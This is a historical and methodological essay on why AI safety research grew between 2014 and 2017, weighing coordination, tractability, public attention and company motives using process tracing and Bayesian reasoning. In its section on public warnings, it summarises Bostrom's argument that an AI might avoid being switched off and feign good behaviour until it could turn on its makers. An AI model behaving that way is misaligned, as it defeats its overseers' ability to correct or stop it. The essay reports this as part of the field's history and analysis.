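# Why AI safety research and funding grew in the mid-2010s: coordination, tractability and public attention

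## What has to be explained, and how the explanations can be tested

AI safety is research meant to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious unintended harm. Between 2014 and 2017 it grew from the work of two small institutes into a field with dozens of funded projects, workshops at AI conferences and safety teams inside leading AI companies. People disagree about why. Some credit a connected group of researchers and funders who set out to build the field. Others think advances in AI had made the problems possible to work on, or that AI was just getting more public attention.

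AI safety has no settled definition, and every figure for the field's growth depends on the definition used. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) covers a narrow version, AI existential safety, which concerns only risks to humanity on the scale of extinction or worse. Broader definitions also include everyday failures of present systems. Under either definition, much of the work concerns alignment, which means making a system behave according to the values of a particular person, an institution or humanity as a whole.

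Most current AI uses deep learning, the training of large neural networks (computing systems loosely modelled on the brain) on many examples. Neural networks are decades old, but hardware became fast enough to train large ones only around 2012. Within a few years, as Burden recounts, they recognised images well, played most Atari video games at human level and beat a world champion at the board game Go.

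Effective altruism is a movement whose members direct money and careers to where they estimate these will do the most good. It was a main source of early funding for AI safety, so whether organisers built the field depends largely on what the movement's members and the people around them did.

### The growth

*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post by Seb Farquhar for AI Impacts, reports that in 2014 the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California did almost all the work aimed at existential risk from AI, and spent $1.75m between them. It reports that by 2016 more than 50 organisations had programmes and together spent perhaps $6.6m. The field still had few researchers. At the end of 2016 MIRI had seven research fellows, Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers,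 most of them new, and OpenAI and Google Brain had perhaps 0.5 to 1.5. Safety papers also started to reach mainstream AI researchers. Nate Soares and colleagues published one on shut-down buttons through a workshop at a major AI conference in 2015, and in 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* listed safety problems for machine learning researchers.

### Four explanations

Coordination means deliberate action by connected people and funders to make the field grow, through conferences, open letters, grants, hiring and career advice. Spending and organising of this kind, which aims to add researchers and institutions rather than produce a particular result, is called field-building.

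A problem is tractable to the extent that researchers can make progress on it, and recognise that progress, with the methods and systems they have. Burden describes the safety work of the 2000s as largely theoretical and says that many of its problems seemed intractable, partly because it concerned a "superintelligence" that could by definition outsmart people at every turn. Deep learning gave researchers real systems to experiment on.

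Salience is how much attention a subject gets from the press, the public and prominent people, whether or not anyone can do useful work on it. For example, *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, received media coverage, and Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it.

Company self-interest is another possible explanation. A company might set up a safety team because unreliable products lose customers, because it hopes to head off regulation, or because the researchers it wants to hire care about safety. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) gives reason to take the hiring motive seriously. AI researchers were so scarce that people with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year, and employees in that position can press demands on management. The paper's main examples are protests at Google, including one against a military contract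 and one against a censored search engine for China, so applying the argument to safety teams is an inference. The argument also makes self-interest harder to separate from coordination, because a company that gives in to organised employees is acting both in its own interest and under pressure.

Each explanation leads to different expectations.

| If the main cause was | Growth should follow | The first to enter should be | They should study | If money or attention goes away |
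|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | conferences, grants and recruitment drives | people with ties to the organisers | problems on the organisers' agendas | growth slows when grants end, even while AI advances |
| Tractability | new methods and systems that allow experiments | machine learning researchers, with or without such ties | problems they can test on current systems | little changes, because researchers find other money |
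| Salience | famous books, warnings and AI victories in the news | newcomers of all kinds, many outside technical research | whatever the public is worried about, workable or not | interest fades with the headlines |
| Company self-interest | product launches, hiring contests and threats of regulation | company employees | failures that hurt products or reputations | company teams shrink when they cost more than they bring in |

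The last column, on what happens when a cause is withdrawn, would be the most informative if history offered clean cases. If a grant programme ended while AI kept advancing and stayed in the news, a slowdown in safety research would be hard to explain by anything except coordination. AI Impacts published Farquhar's warning of a possible "funding cliff", because the academic grants that supported FHI and the grantees of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit organisation, were due to end in 2018. But FLI had already announced a second round. Withdrawals are usually hard to interpret because somebody replaces the funding, or the people trained under the first grants have already found jobs.

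The column on problems studied has a different advantage, because papers are public and dated. Wang (2026), in a paper on causal claims about single cases, argues that the features of an outcome can help to evaluate what caused it. The relevant feature here is the content of the research. MIRI's 2014 technical agenda placed little emphasis on deep learning. If the newcomers of 2016 had taken up MIRI's mathematics, the organisers' influence would be the natural explanation. If they had studied misbehaving game-playing programs, machine learning itself would be a better candidate. This test is limited, though, because a funder can pay for work without choosing its subject. AI Impacts reports that academic technical research on safety was very diverse by early 2017, even though most of its money came through FLI.

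### Growth from within and growth from outside conditions

The four explanations reflect a broader distinction between what members of a field do themselves and what their surroundings allow. Belfield comes close to this distinction when he asks why AI researchers had managed to influence companies and governments. He treats them as an "epistemic community", a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about their subject and a common policy project, and he borrows five conditions under which such networks tend to succeed. Three lie mostly outside the network. The issue has to be uncertain and salient, decision-makers have to be within reach, and the subject has to have respected data and fit the norms of existing institutions. The other two depend on the members, who need to get involved early and form a more credible and cohesive coalition than their competitors.

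Belfield judges that AI researchers enjoyed all five conditions. This is a plausible explanation of their success, but their case is a poor test of it, because when every condition holds we cannot tell which ones mattered. Belfield also discloses that he was an Associate Fellow of one of the new centres he lists among the community's achievements.

By this distinction, coordination came from inside the AI safety field and public attention came mostly from outside it. Tractability had sources in both. Faster hardware and better neural networks came mostly from people who were not thinking about safety, but organisers often did the work of turning "a powerful AI might misbehave" into a problem that a graduate student could start on.

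### Why the explanations are hard to separate

Progress in AI makes safety research more tractable and also attracts public attention. When a program beats a Go champion, for example, researchers have a new kind of system to study and newspapers report the win. Burden credits the deep learning revolution with drawing talent and money into the field, and says the publicity around *Superintelligence* "may have contributed" to the growth. He does not estimate how much each contributed.

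Organisers can also raise both public attention and tractability. Belfield notes that a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 led to an open letter, which over 8,000 people have signed, and an accompanying research agenda. The letter publicised the issue, and the agenda listed things to work on. Bostrom's book is equally hard to classify. It made AI risk widely known, but Bostrom ran one of the two institutes that then made up the field, and Farquhar remarks that the book arguably counts as outreach by the safety community. Musk, who had praised the book, also gave money that went through FLI to a strategy centre at FHI. This can accurately be described either as attention leading to funding or as organisers finding a donor.

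Causation may also run the other way. Funders follow the news and talk to researchers, so a funder may enter a field because it expects the field to grow. Its grants would then come before the growth without having caused it.

Yearly dates do little to separate the explanations, because money, workable problems and official attention all came in the same year. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, a secondary source, lists under 2016 the funder Open Philanthropy's decision to make AI safety a focus area, the publication of *Concrete Problems*, the launch of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and the Obama administration's efforts to understand the subject.

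### Growth against the growth of AI as a whole

AI research was expanding quickly, so AI safety would have grown even if its share of that research had stayed the same. Explanations specific to safety, such as the work of organisers, have to account for the change in its share.

There are few good benchmarks for the growth in safety spending. According to provisional data from AI Impacts, equity deals with AI startups were worth about $5bn in 2016, after growing by around 50% a year. At that rate, their value would have multiplied by 2.25 in two years. Safety spending multiplied by about 3.75 between 2014 and 2016, so it rose by about two-thirds relative to startup deals. By this rough estimate, a good part of the increase in safety spending matched the growth of AI, but the rise relative to startup deals still has to be explained.

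I would not lean on that number, would be the reaction of any careful accountant, and there are three good reasons for it.

Startup deals reflect investor interest, which is a poor measure of how much research is being done. The starting sum was so small that one large grant could change the result. Farquhar costed each industry researcher at roughly $300,000 a year, so if someone left a lightly funded non-profit for OpenAI, recorded spending on their work could rise about tenfold even though the field had gained no one.

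Even a well-measured rise in safety's share of AI research and funding would not show that coordination caused it. The share could also have risen because new systems reduced the difficulty of safety questions faster than that of other AI questions, or because press coverage focused on the dangers.

### Process tracing

Historians cannot rerun 2015 without the conference, but they can use process tracing, a method for testing causal claims about a single case. They work out what evidence each rival explanation should have left, such as who wrote to whom, what happened first and what people said before they knew the outcome, and then look for it.

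A hoop test sets a condition that a claim must meet. Failing the test rules the claim out, but passing it proves little. BetterEvaluation, a resource on evaluation methods, gives timing as an example, since a cause must come before its outcome. One of the new groups on Belfield's list, Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning, dates from December 2014, so the Puerto Rico conference a month later cannot have caused its creation. Earlier organising might still have played a part, and a narrow definition of AI safety would exclude a group concerned with fairness. Timing does not rule out any of the broader explanations for the growth, because MIRI's predecessor (2000), the breakthrough in deep learning (2012) and Bostrom's book (2014) all came before it.

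In a smoking-gun test, finding a particular piece of evidence strongly supports the claim, while failing to find it weakens the claim only slightly. For coordination, an example would be a dated email in which a research director writes that he is hiring a safety team because of what he heard in Puerto Rico. Most such emails, if anyone wrote them, will never become public.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, puts numbers on this:

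posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of one explanation against another before the evidence comes in. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is. Suppose the email would turn up with probability 0.2 if coordination was the main cause and 0.05 if tractability was. The ratio is then 4, so a reader who began at even odds should move to 4 to 1, or 80%, in favour of coordination, and a sceptic who began at 1 to 4 should move to even odds. If the email does not turn up, the ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.95, or about 0.84, and the reader who began at even odds drops only to 46%.

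The probabilities 0.2 and 0.05 come from an illustration by the political scientist Andrew Bennett. In *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, Fairfield and Charman (2017) consider evidence of that strength too weak to be called a smoking gun. They measure the weight of evidence in decibels, as ten times the base-ten logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so a ratio of 4 is about 6 decibels. They suggest about 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000, for decisive evidence. Five clues with a ratio of 4 each would reach that level together (4⁵ = 1,024), but only if each clue is still as informative once the others are known. For example, two organisers' accounts of the same meeting count for less than two full clues if the organisers have shared their memories with each other.

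Much of the evidence on this subject comes from insiders' recollections. Fairfield and Charman advise treating the fact that someone made a claim as the evidence, and keeping that separate from whether the claim is true. An organiser, for example, might credit his own conference whether or not it was decisive. If the probability that he would do so is 0.9 if it was decisive and 0.6 if it was not (both numbers are invented), his testimony has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises a reader's confidence that the conference was decisive from 50% to 60%. The same testimony would be stronger evidence if it came from a rival who had every reason to claim the idea for himself.

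Prior odds are harder to justify. Fairfield and Charman allow researchers to start from equal odds, or to report only the likelihood ratios and let readers supply their own priors. The history of other fields gives some reason to give coordination higher prior odds. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) examines deliberate attempts to build young fields, and according to the summary Open Philanthropy published, workshops, fellowships and research centres often work.

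### When two causes need each other

Bayes' rule in this form compares mutually exclusive explanations, but coordination and tractability could both explain the growth. Zaks (2017), in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, calls mutually exclusive explanations "exceedingly rare" in social science. Fairfield and Charman respond by treating each mixture of causes as a separate rival explanation. For AI safety, the rivals would be "predominantly coordination", "both, but mostly coordination", "both about equally", and so on to "predominantly tractability". They admit that researchers must then define "mostly" exactly, and that this is harder when the causes interact.

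An invented example shows how much trouble. Let the size of the field, in arbitrary units, depend on two causes as follows.

| | Without tractability | With tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Without coordination | 1 | 3 |
| With coordination | 2 | 8 |

When coordination and tractability are both present, the field grows from 1 unit to 8. Without coordination it reaches only 3, a loss of 5, and without tractability it reaches only 2, a loss of 6. These losses add up to 11, more than the total gain of 7, because they count some of the growth twice. Coordination alone adds 1 unit and tractability alone adds 2. The other 4 units appear only when both causes are present, so they are lost when either one is removed.

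In the 1950s, the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised a rule for dividing a joint gain of this sort. The rule adds the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the amount each cause adds. Coordination adds 1 when it comes first and 5 when it comes second, an average of 3. Tractability adds 2 when it comes first and 6 when it comes second, an average of 4. These shares sum to 7 because the rule splits the 4 joint units equally between the two causes. The equal split is a convention about fairness, and archival evidence could not confirm or refute it.

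So an admirer of the organisers can truthfully say that the field would have lost 5 of its 7 units of growth without them, and a sceptic can truthfully say that organisers alone would have added only 1, because they are comparing different pairs of cells in the table. We can roughly fill in some of the cells from history. The years before deep learning took off had organisers but not modern methods, so they approximate the lower left cell. The upper right cell, modern methods without organisers, is much harder to observe, and the case for coordination depends on it.

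We can't say which cause produced the growth in AI safety work until we specify a counterfactual, including which cause to remove, what to hold fixed, and when to measure the field. The date matters because the absence of a conference might have delayed the growth by two years without preventing it. One counterfactual question is how many people would have been working on AI safety at the end of 2017 if the Future of Life Institute had awarded no grants in 2015 but deep learning and press coverage had developed exactly as they did.

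## Organised effort with little growth, 2000 to 2013

Between 2000 and 2013, people worried about advanced AI had a dedicated institute, an annual conference, a busy website and some rich donors, but the field stayed tiny. The period is only a rough test of how much coordination could do without modern methods, partly because the organisers spent the first several years trying to build a safe AI themselves rather than develop a field of researchers.

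### The organisations

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist without a university post, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. It took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in early 2013. Until 2006 its official purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In 2001 the institute began developing Flare, a programming language for building such an AI, but it had abandoned the language by 2003.

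The institute did more to win supporters after it moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005. Peter Thiel, a technology investor, matched $100,000 of donations that winter. From 2006 to 2012 the institute ran the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference that brought together researchers, futurists and the general public. Yudkowsky also wrote the Sequences, a long series of online essays on clear thinking that became the core reading of LessWrong, a discussion site that opened in 2009.

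The institute's finances barely changed in these years. Holden Karnofsky (2011), who co-led the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed its staff and noted expenses of around $500,000 a year, compared with a 2009 budget of $541,080. Income over the previous year was between $500,000 and $700,000, including $250,000 from Thiel. Four full-time employees earned between $36,000 and $80,000, and research fellows got room and board, with some also receiving $1,500 a month. The staff said they had no immediate plans for additional money, though a team to build a Friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year.

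FHI had a more prestigious home, at Oxford. In 2005 the entrepreneur James Martin gave the university more than £70m, then the largest gift in its history, and according to *The Misfit Prodigy* a small portion of it paid for Bostrom's new institute. Cambridge followed with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which drew press coverage in November 2012 before it had done much research. Burden recounts that the astronomer Martin Rees, one of CSER's founders, had earlier placed the best-known prophets of a technological "singularity" at or beyond "the visionary fringe". This was a common view of the people associated with the early field. Timelines Wiki describes AI safety work before 2013 as closely tied to transhumanism, a movement that hopes to enhance human beings through technology.

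### A panel of insiders

Mainstream AI researchers looked at the long-term risks in 2008, when Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI. Horvitz was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society. AAAI lists 25 panel members, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Barbara Grosz and Tom Mitchell. Nobody from the Singularity Institute or FHI was on the panel. One of its three groups considered loss of control and the "intelligence explosion", an old conjecture that machines able to design better machines would quickly surpass human intelligence. The members met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California.

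*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), by the panel's co-chairs, reported overall scepticism about both an intelligence explosion and any large-scale loss of control. The panel suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and turning attention to nearer problems. It did see value in research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and some members wanted technical work to define an intelligence explosion properly.

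The panel did not lead to a research programme. The choice of Asilomar recalled a 1975 meeting there on recombinant DNA, but Horvitz and Selman stressed that the biologists had just learned to modify genetic material and had paused some of their own experiments, whereas AI researchers thought their field was moving rather slowly. The panel's report was still titled *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* when an anthology reprinted it in 2012 (Horvitz and Selman, 2012). In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) explains that many of the topics would not have been easy to address in a single setting. He wanted a permanent study at a university, but he did not propose one to Stanford until early 2014.

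Bart Selman, the other co-chair, later gave his own explanation in a set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*. Panel members, he wrote, felt no great urgency and found the warnings, which came from outside AI, alarmist. Five years later a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly, he says, because machine perception had started to work. Earlier systems could plan and reason only if somebody gave them a description of the world, and Stanley, Thrun's driverless car of 2005, drove "blind".

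A historian might give Selman's testimony some weight, because he could easily have credited organisers such as the Future of Life Institute, which hosts the slides. But he describes a change in how soon researchers expected powerful AI, and a researcher can become worried without knowing what to work on.

### What there was to work on

In 2009, AI safety research had little in common with the work that machine learning researchers did. They usually pick a task, train a system on data and measure whether its errors fall. The Singularity Institute studied imagined agents, programs that choose whichever action they expect to score highest on a utility function. A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a score. The Friendly AI project aimed to find one that people could safely live with, and to make sure the agent kept it while rewriting its own code.

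Finding the function was mostly a philosophical task. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", under which an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up closer together, wherever their wishes would then agree. The proposal contained nothing that researchers could train or test. Burden notes that it left open how much agreement was enough, and that Yudkowsky meant it as a design philosophy rather than a blueprint.

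Keeping the function intact led to proper mathematics. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action is safe, and suppose it wants to build a successor that works in the same way. Before it can approve the successor, it has to establish that anything T proves safe really is safe. Löb's theorem gets in the way:

if T proves "if P is provable in T, then P is true", then T proves P.

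So if T could prove that everything it proves is true, it would prove every statement, including false ones. An agent of this kind can approve only successors that reason in a weaker system, and their successors must use a weaker one still. The institute called this the Löbian obstacle. It is a real problem for logicians, but it did not concern any program that anyone was running.

The fellows of 2011 were also trying to formalise "updateless" decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before seeing its evidence. The approach matters when an agent faces copies of itself or others that can predict its choices. For example, two copies of one program might each have to decide whether to cooperate with the other or cheat. In standard game theory, each player treats the other's choice as fixed, so cheating is the better option. But the copies will make the same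 choice, and both do better if they cooperate.

Even an interested outsider would have struggled to find these problems. MIRI (2013) admitted that newcomers had difficulty catching up on its strategic research because most of the analysis had never been written up clearly. Staff also had a reason to withhold some work. They told Karnofsky in 2011 that generally useful knowledge about building AI might help someone else build a dangerous AI first.

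### Karnofsky's critique

In a blog post for GiveWell (2010), Karnofsky called the risks and benefits of AI enormous and thought it a shame that many people laughed off the subject, but he did not consider the Singularity Institute a strong choice for donors. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) gave his reasons at length on LessWrong, where he expected everyone interested to see them.

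Karnofsky's first objection was that even if the institute finished a Friendly AI and 100 of the world's best-qualified people checked the argument for its safety, switching it on would have a more than 90% chance of ending in disaster. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

He then argued that the institute had overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, but it does not drive the car. A far more capable AI could work like this too, and people could use it to experiment safely before building any agent.

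His remaining objection was that the institute's scenario was too specific. He thought it more than 90% likely that the institute's distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant or meaningless, and he compared some of its work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

Much of this amounts to saying that the problem was not yet tractable. The same difficulty had come up a year earlier in an exchange published by GiveWell (2011). Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had become a donor after spending several days in the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal of the institute's ideas and finding none. He wanted practical safety tools, such as hidden "tripwires" to shut down a misbehaving AI, but conceded that their value was hard to assess because nobody knew how far off the relevant systems were. Karnofsky answered that this was exactly his issue.

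But the critique also covered failings that had nothing to do with the state of AI. Karnofsky complained that few impressive people endorsed the institute's actual views, that it had few achievements an outsider could recognise, and that its staff spent much of their time on blog posts and rationality training. A thief had taken $118,803 in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget. He advised donors who cared about extinction risks to set money aside for better opportunities. (He later changed his mind about much of this and became a major funder of the field.)

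Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's new executive director, read a draft and largely agreed. He thought the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or wrong but never clearly answered in writing. In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he recalled that when he phoned the institute's advisers after his appointment, most told him nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he lacked the ability to run the organisation.

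The institute conceded less on the theory. It replied that a powerful tool would have hidden dangers too, so people would need safety experts whichever kind of AI they built. It also defended its years of blogging and conferences, saying that until very recently it had lacked the money and recruits for a serious research team. This is hard to reconcile with what its staff said in 2011, that they had no immediate plans for more funding, unless they thought only a much larger sum would have made a difference.

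### The turn to mathematics

In 2013 MIRI dropped most of its other activities. Rationality training moved to a separate organisation, and Singularity University acquired the Summit. MIRI said it would put less effort into public outreach because FHI and CSER could now do it with university prestige that MIRI could not match. MIRI's *2013 in Review* lists a new website and a few talks among the little direct outreach it still did.

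MIRI planned to spend its research money mainly on the mathematics of Friendly AI. It argued that strategic research on AI risk put academics off because it was speculative and rested on assumptions they might not share. Mathematicians, it said, could quickly grasp a crisply stated problem and work on it without caring whether it mattered to the world. When MIRI posted a draft result online, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented within hours. The result had come from a four-person workshop, and MIRI expected later workshops to cost about $5,000 each.

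By 2013 the organisers themselves saw a shortage of well-stated problems as an obstacle, but they were slow to remove it. In a conversation that October, published by Open Philanthropy (2013), Yudkowsky's next task was still to describe "a bunch of open problems in Friendly AI", perhaps on Facebook. A MIRI notice reposted by Brent (2014) lists the visitors in that conversation as Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. Steinhardt and Amodei later co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016).

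### The deep-learning breakthrough

Meanwhile, an image-recognition competition had changed the rest of AI. Entrants in the ImageNet challenge trained programs on about 1.2 million labelled photographs to sort new ones into 1,000 categories. In 2012 a neural network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto failed to include the right answer in its five guesses for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Many researchers had moved away from neural networks, as Selman points out, and the success surprised the field.

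Other researchers could now connect working perception to the planning and reasoning methods they already had. Google, Facebook and Baidu invested on a scale that Selman considered unprecedented in AI, and Google bought the start-up DeepMind in 2014. A chart reproduced by Burden shows the computation used to train leading systems doubling about every two years before 2010, and every 5.7 months from then until around 2015. Over three years, the earlier rate gives nearly threefold growth and the later rate about eightyfold.

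Safety funding did not jump with the breakthrough in image recognition. MIRI's strategy of April 2013 does not mention deep learning and describes the institute as "somewhat funding limited" in hiring researchers. Even in 2014, MIRI and FHI together spent only $1.75m addressing existential risk from AI, according to Farquhar. This delay is evidence against the view that breakthroughs in AI promptly bring money for safety. It is weaker evidence against the view that funding grew because the research became more tractable, since a program that labels photographs takes no actions and so gives safety researchers little to study. Neural networks that did take actions, by learning to play games from the screen, came slightly later.

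### Two readings of the stagnation

Organised effort may have produced little growth in these years because there were no workable problems, so even good organisers would have had nothing to offer a machine learning researcher. Another possible explanation is that this was the wrong kind of coordination. The Singularity Institute was badly run, stood outside the universities and spent only about $500,000 a year. On this view, a better-connected group with much more money could have built the field sooner.

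Both readings predict that the field would stay small, so the fact that it did is almost no evidence for one over the other. Particular episodes are more informative. In 2011 the institute's staff said they had no immediate plans for more funding, which makes it less likely that a simple shortage of money was the main obstacle. But a large donor could have paid university researchers directly instead.

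The second reading went untested before 2014 because nobody had combined respected AI researchers, a belief that the problem was serious and millions of dollars in grants. The AAAI panel had the prestige the institute lacked and no field emerged from it, but its members were not trying to create one. They thought the risk was low and wanted to reassure people. FHI took the risk seriously and had Oxford's name behind it, but it started with a small grant and a philosopher in charge.

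There is also some evidence that workable problems already existed. The panel recommended research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems, for which computer scientists had methods in 2009, but nobody funded a programme. Gowers's comment suggests that a well-posed problem could attract a distinguished outsider even without neural networks, though commenting is a much smaller commitment than changing one's research.

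The research proposals submitted once large grants were available would help show which reading is right. A reviewer could sort them by whether the applicant could have written much the same proposal in 2009. If most relied on older methods such as program verification, logic and decision theory, a lack of money and prestige had probably held the field back. If most needed systems that did not exist before 2012, the first reading would be more plausible. The sorting would not settle why people applied, because deep learning might have persuaded a logician that the subject was urgent without changing her methods.

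Dated letters or emails from researchers who heard the arguments before 2012 and declined to get involved would be better evidence. A reply like "I wouldn't know where to start" would support the first reading, and one like "my colleagues would laugh at me" would support the second. Selman's recollections lend a little support to each, since he mentions both the outsiders' alarmism and the later progress in perception.

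Both readings also assume that the early effort failed, but it may have worked slowly. Tallinn's donations and the October 2013 meeting with Steinhardt and Amodei both came out of these years. If many of those who entered the field in 2015 and 2016 had first met its ideas on LessWrong or at a Summit, then some of the later growth was due to the organisers of this period, even though it does not show up in their budgets.

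## Public warnings and two conferences, 2014 to 2017

Karnofsky complained in 2012 that few impressive people endorsed the Singularity Institute's views. By January 2015, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and a co-author of the standard AI textbook had publicly warned about advanced AI, and dozens of well-known researchers had signed an open letter calling for work on its safety. How much of this the organisers brought about depends partly on whether the famous people had reached their views independently, and on whether the researchers who signed had changed their minds or had only become willing to say what they already thought.

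### The warnings

In 2013, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who wrote the standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig of Google, began to speak publicly about the risk from advanced AI. Better-known people followed over the next year and a half.

| Date | Warning | Ties to other people on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Russell raises the risk on a panel at a major AI conference | Knew the earlier arguments |
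| April 2014 | Hawking, Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek publish an article on machines that people might not be able to control | Tegmark co-founded FLI that year |
| July 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* | Ran FHI at Oxford |
| August 2014 | Musk recommends the book and calls AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons | Was responding to Bostrom |
| October 2014 | Musk says that with AI "we are summoning the demon" | Had invested in DeepMind |
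| December 2014 | Hawking tells the BBC that full AI could end the human race | Had co-written the April article |
| January 2015 | Bill Gates says he is concerned too | Said he agreed with Musk |

Hawking and Musk drew public attention to the subject, and Bostrom gave the fullest argument. *Superintelligence* starts from the claim that a machine could combine great intelligence with almost any goal, so a very capable AI would not necessarily care about people. Almost any goal would also give the machine reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, since both would help it achieve that goal. A machine that understood its position might behave well while it was weak and turn on its makers once they could no longer stop it, which Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn". If he is right, a machine's good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that it is safe, and researchers have to work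 out how to control such a machine before anyone builds it.

Many AI researchers disliked the book, and some dismissed it as philosophy. Andrew Ng, who had sat on the 2009 AAAI panel, compared its concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell was harder to dismiss, though some machine learning researchers saw him as a specialist in the older style of AI that their methods had replaced.

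The seven warnings amount to perhaps two or three independent judgements. Musk was partly reacting to Bostrom, Gates cited Musk, and Hawking co-wrote his first warning with a founder of FLI. Russell has the best claim to independence because he was an AI researcher with a reputation to lose and he spoke before Bostrom's book came out. But he had also met the ideas elsewhere, since the third edition of his textbook had cited Yudkowsky on Friendly AI.

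People who were already organising around AI risk supplied the argument in most of these warnings, but not the audience. Hawking, for example, was famous enough that newspapers would have printed his opinion on almost any subject. If FHI and FLI had never existed, Russell would probably still have spoken, and Musk might have too, because he knew people at DeepMind who took the risk seriously. But the public debate would have lacked its main book and at least one of its main articles.

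### How much attention AI received

Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, measured coverage of AI in the *New York Times* from January 1986 to the middle of 2016. From more than three million articles they took over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They paid three online workers per paragraph to judge whether it was really about AI, how optimistic it was, and which of a list of hopes and fears it expressed. Horvitz had himself taken part in the debate they were measuring, as co-chair of the AAAI panel and an organiser of both FLI conferences.

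AI's share of the newspaper's articles was lowest in 1995 and began to climb steeply in late 2009. It was more than four times as high in 2016 as in 2009, according to *Long-term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, HackerNoon's summary of the study. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period.

The climb therefore began more than four years before Hawking's article. Fast and Horvitz do not claim to know the cause, but they note that the climb followed the revival of neural networks and a front-page story about the AAAI panel. One of the examples they quote of fear about losing control is a 2009 article about computer scientists debating whether to limit their research. The article almost certainly describes the same panel, though its members had meant to reassure people.

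General attention to AI doesn't explain well why safety research grew, because attention rose for about five years while the field stayed tiny. Fear of losing control of AI is a more relevant measure. The share of AI articles that mentioned it was more than three times as high in recent years as in the 1980s. But the workers found only 231 mentions in thirty years, and a mention counted if just one of the three workers saw it. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on a different topic, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it picked out were mistakes. Fewer than eight mentions a year is too few to tell whether the warnings of 2014 caused a jump or came during a rise that had already begun.

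Fast and Horvitz found a similar rise in posts on Reddit, a large discussion site, between 2010 and 2015, so it is less likely that the trend reflects only the choices of one newspaper's editors. The check is only partly independent, though, because they found the posts with a program trained on the same workers' labels.

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. The match was front-page news in many countries. The *Times* data are yearly totals that end soon afterwards, so they cannot isolate the match's effect. The match took place fourteen months after FLI's first conference, so it cannot have caused the conference or the open letter that came out of it. If it drew researchers into AI safety, that could only have contributed to growth from the spring of 2016 onwards.

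### Puerto Rico, January 2015

FLI held the conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January. Jaan Tallinn, the Singularity Institute donor, paid for it, and CSER, which he had co-founded, helped organise it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists a scientific organising committee of eleven, including Russell, Norvig, the three founders of DeepMind and both co-chairs of the AAAI panel.

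About 80 people came. Yudkowsky and Bostrom, whose institutes had no one on the AAAI panel, spent a long weekend there with some of the most respected people in AI. These included Tom Mitchell, who had been on the panel; Tom Dietterich, the president of AAAI; and Ilya Sutskever, one of the three researchers behind the 2012 ImageNet result. Jacob Steinhardt, who had taken part in the 2013 conversation with Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, also came.

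The organisers kept journalists out, and nobody could repeat another person's remarks without permission, so a researcher could admit to a worry or ask a naive question about superintelligence without seeing it reported in the press. The programme also mixed the controversial subject with more ordinary ones. It opened with overview talks on law, economics and the future of AI, followed by an afternoon on jobs and a morning on how and when people might build human-level AI. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke about the intelligence explosion late on the second full day, in a session on whether it was science or fiction. Each afternoon had more than two hours for breakout sessions and free time on the beach.

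By the end of the meeting, essentially everyone there had signed an open letter, according to FLI's review of the year (Conn, 2015). The letter called for research to make AI more robust and beneficial, and endorsed a longer document on research priorities. As the meeting closed, Musk announced a $10 million donation for this research. Newspapers around the world reported both the letter and the donation.

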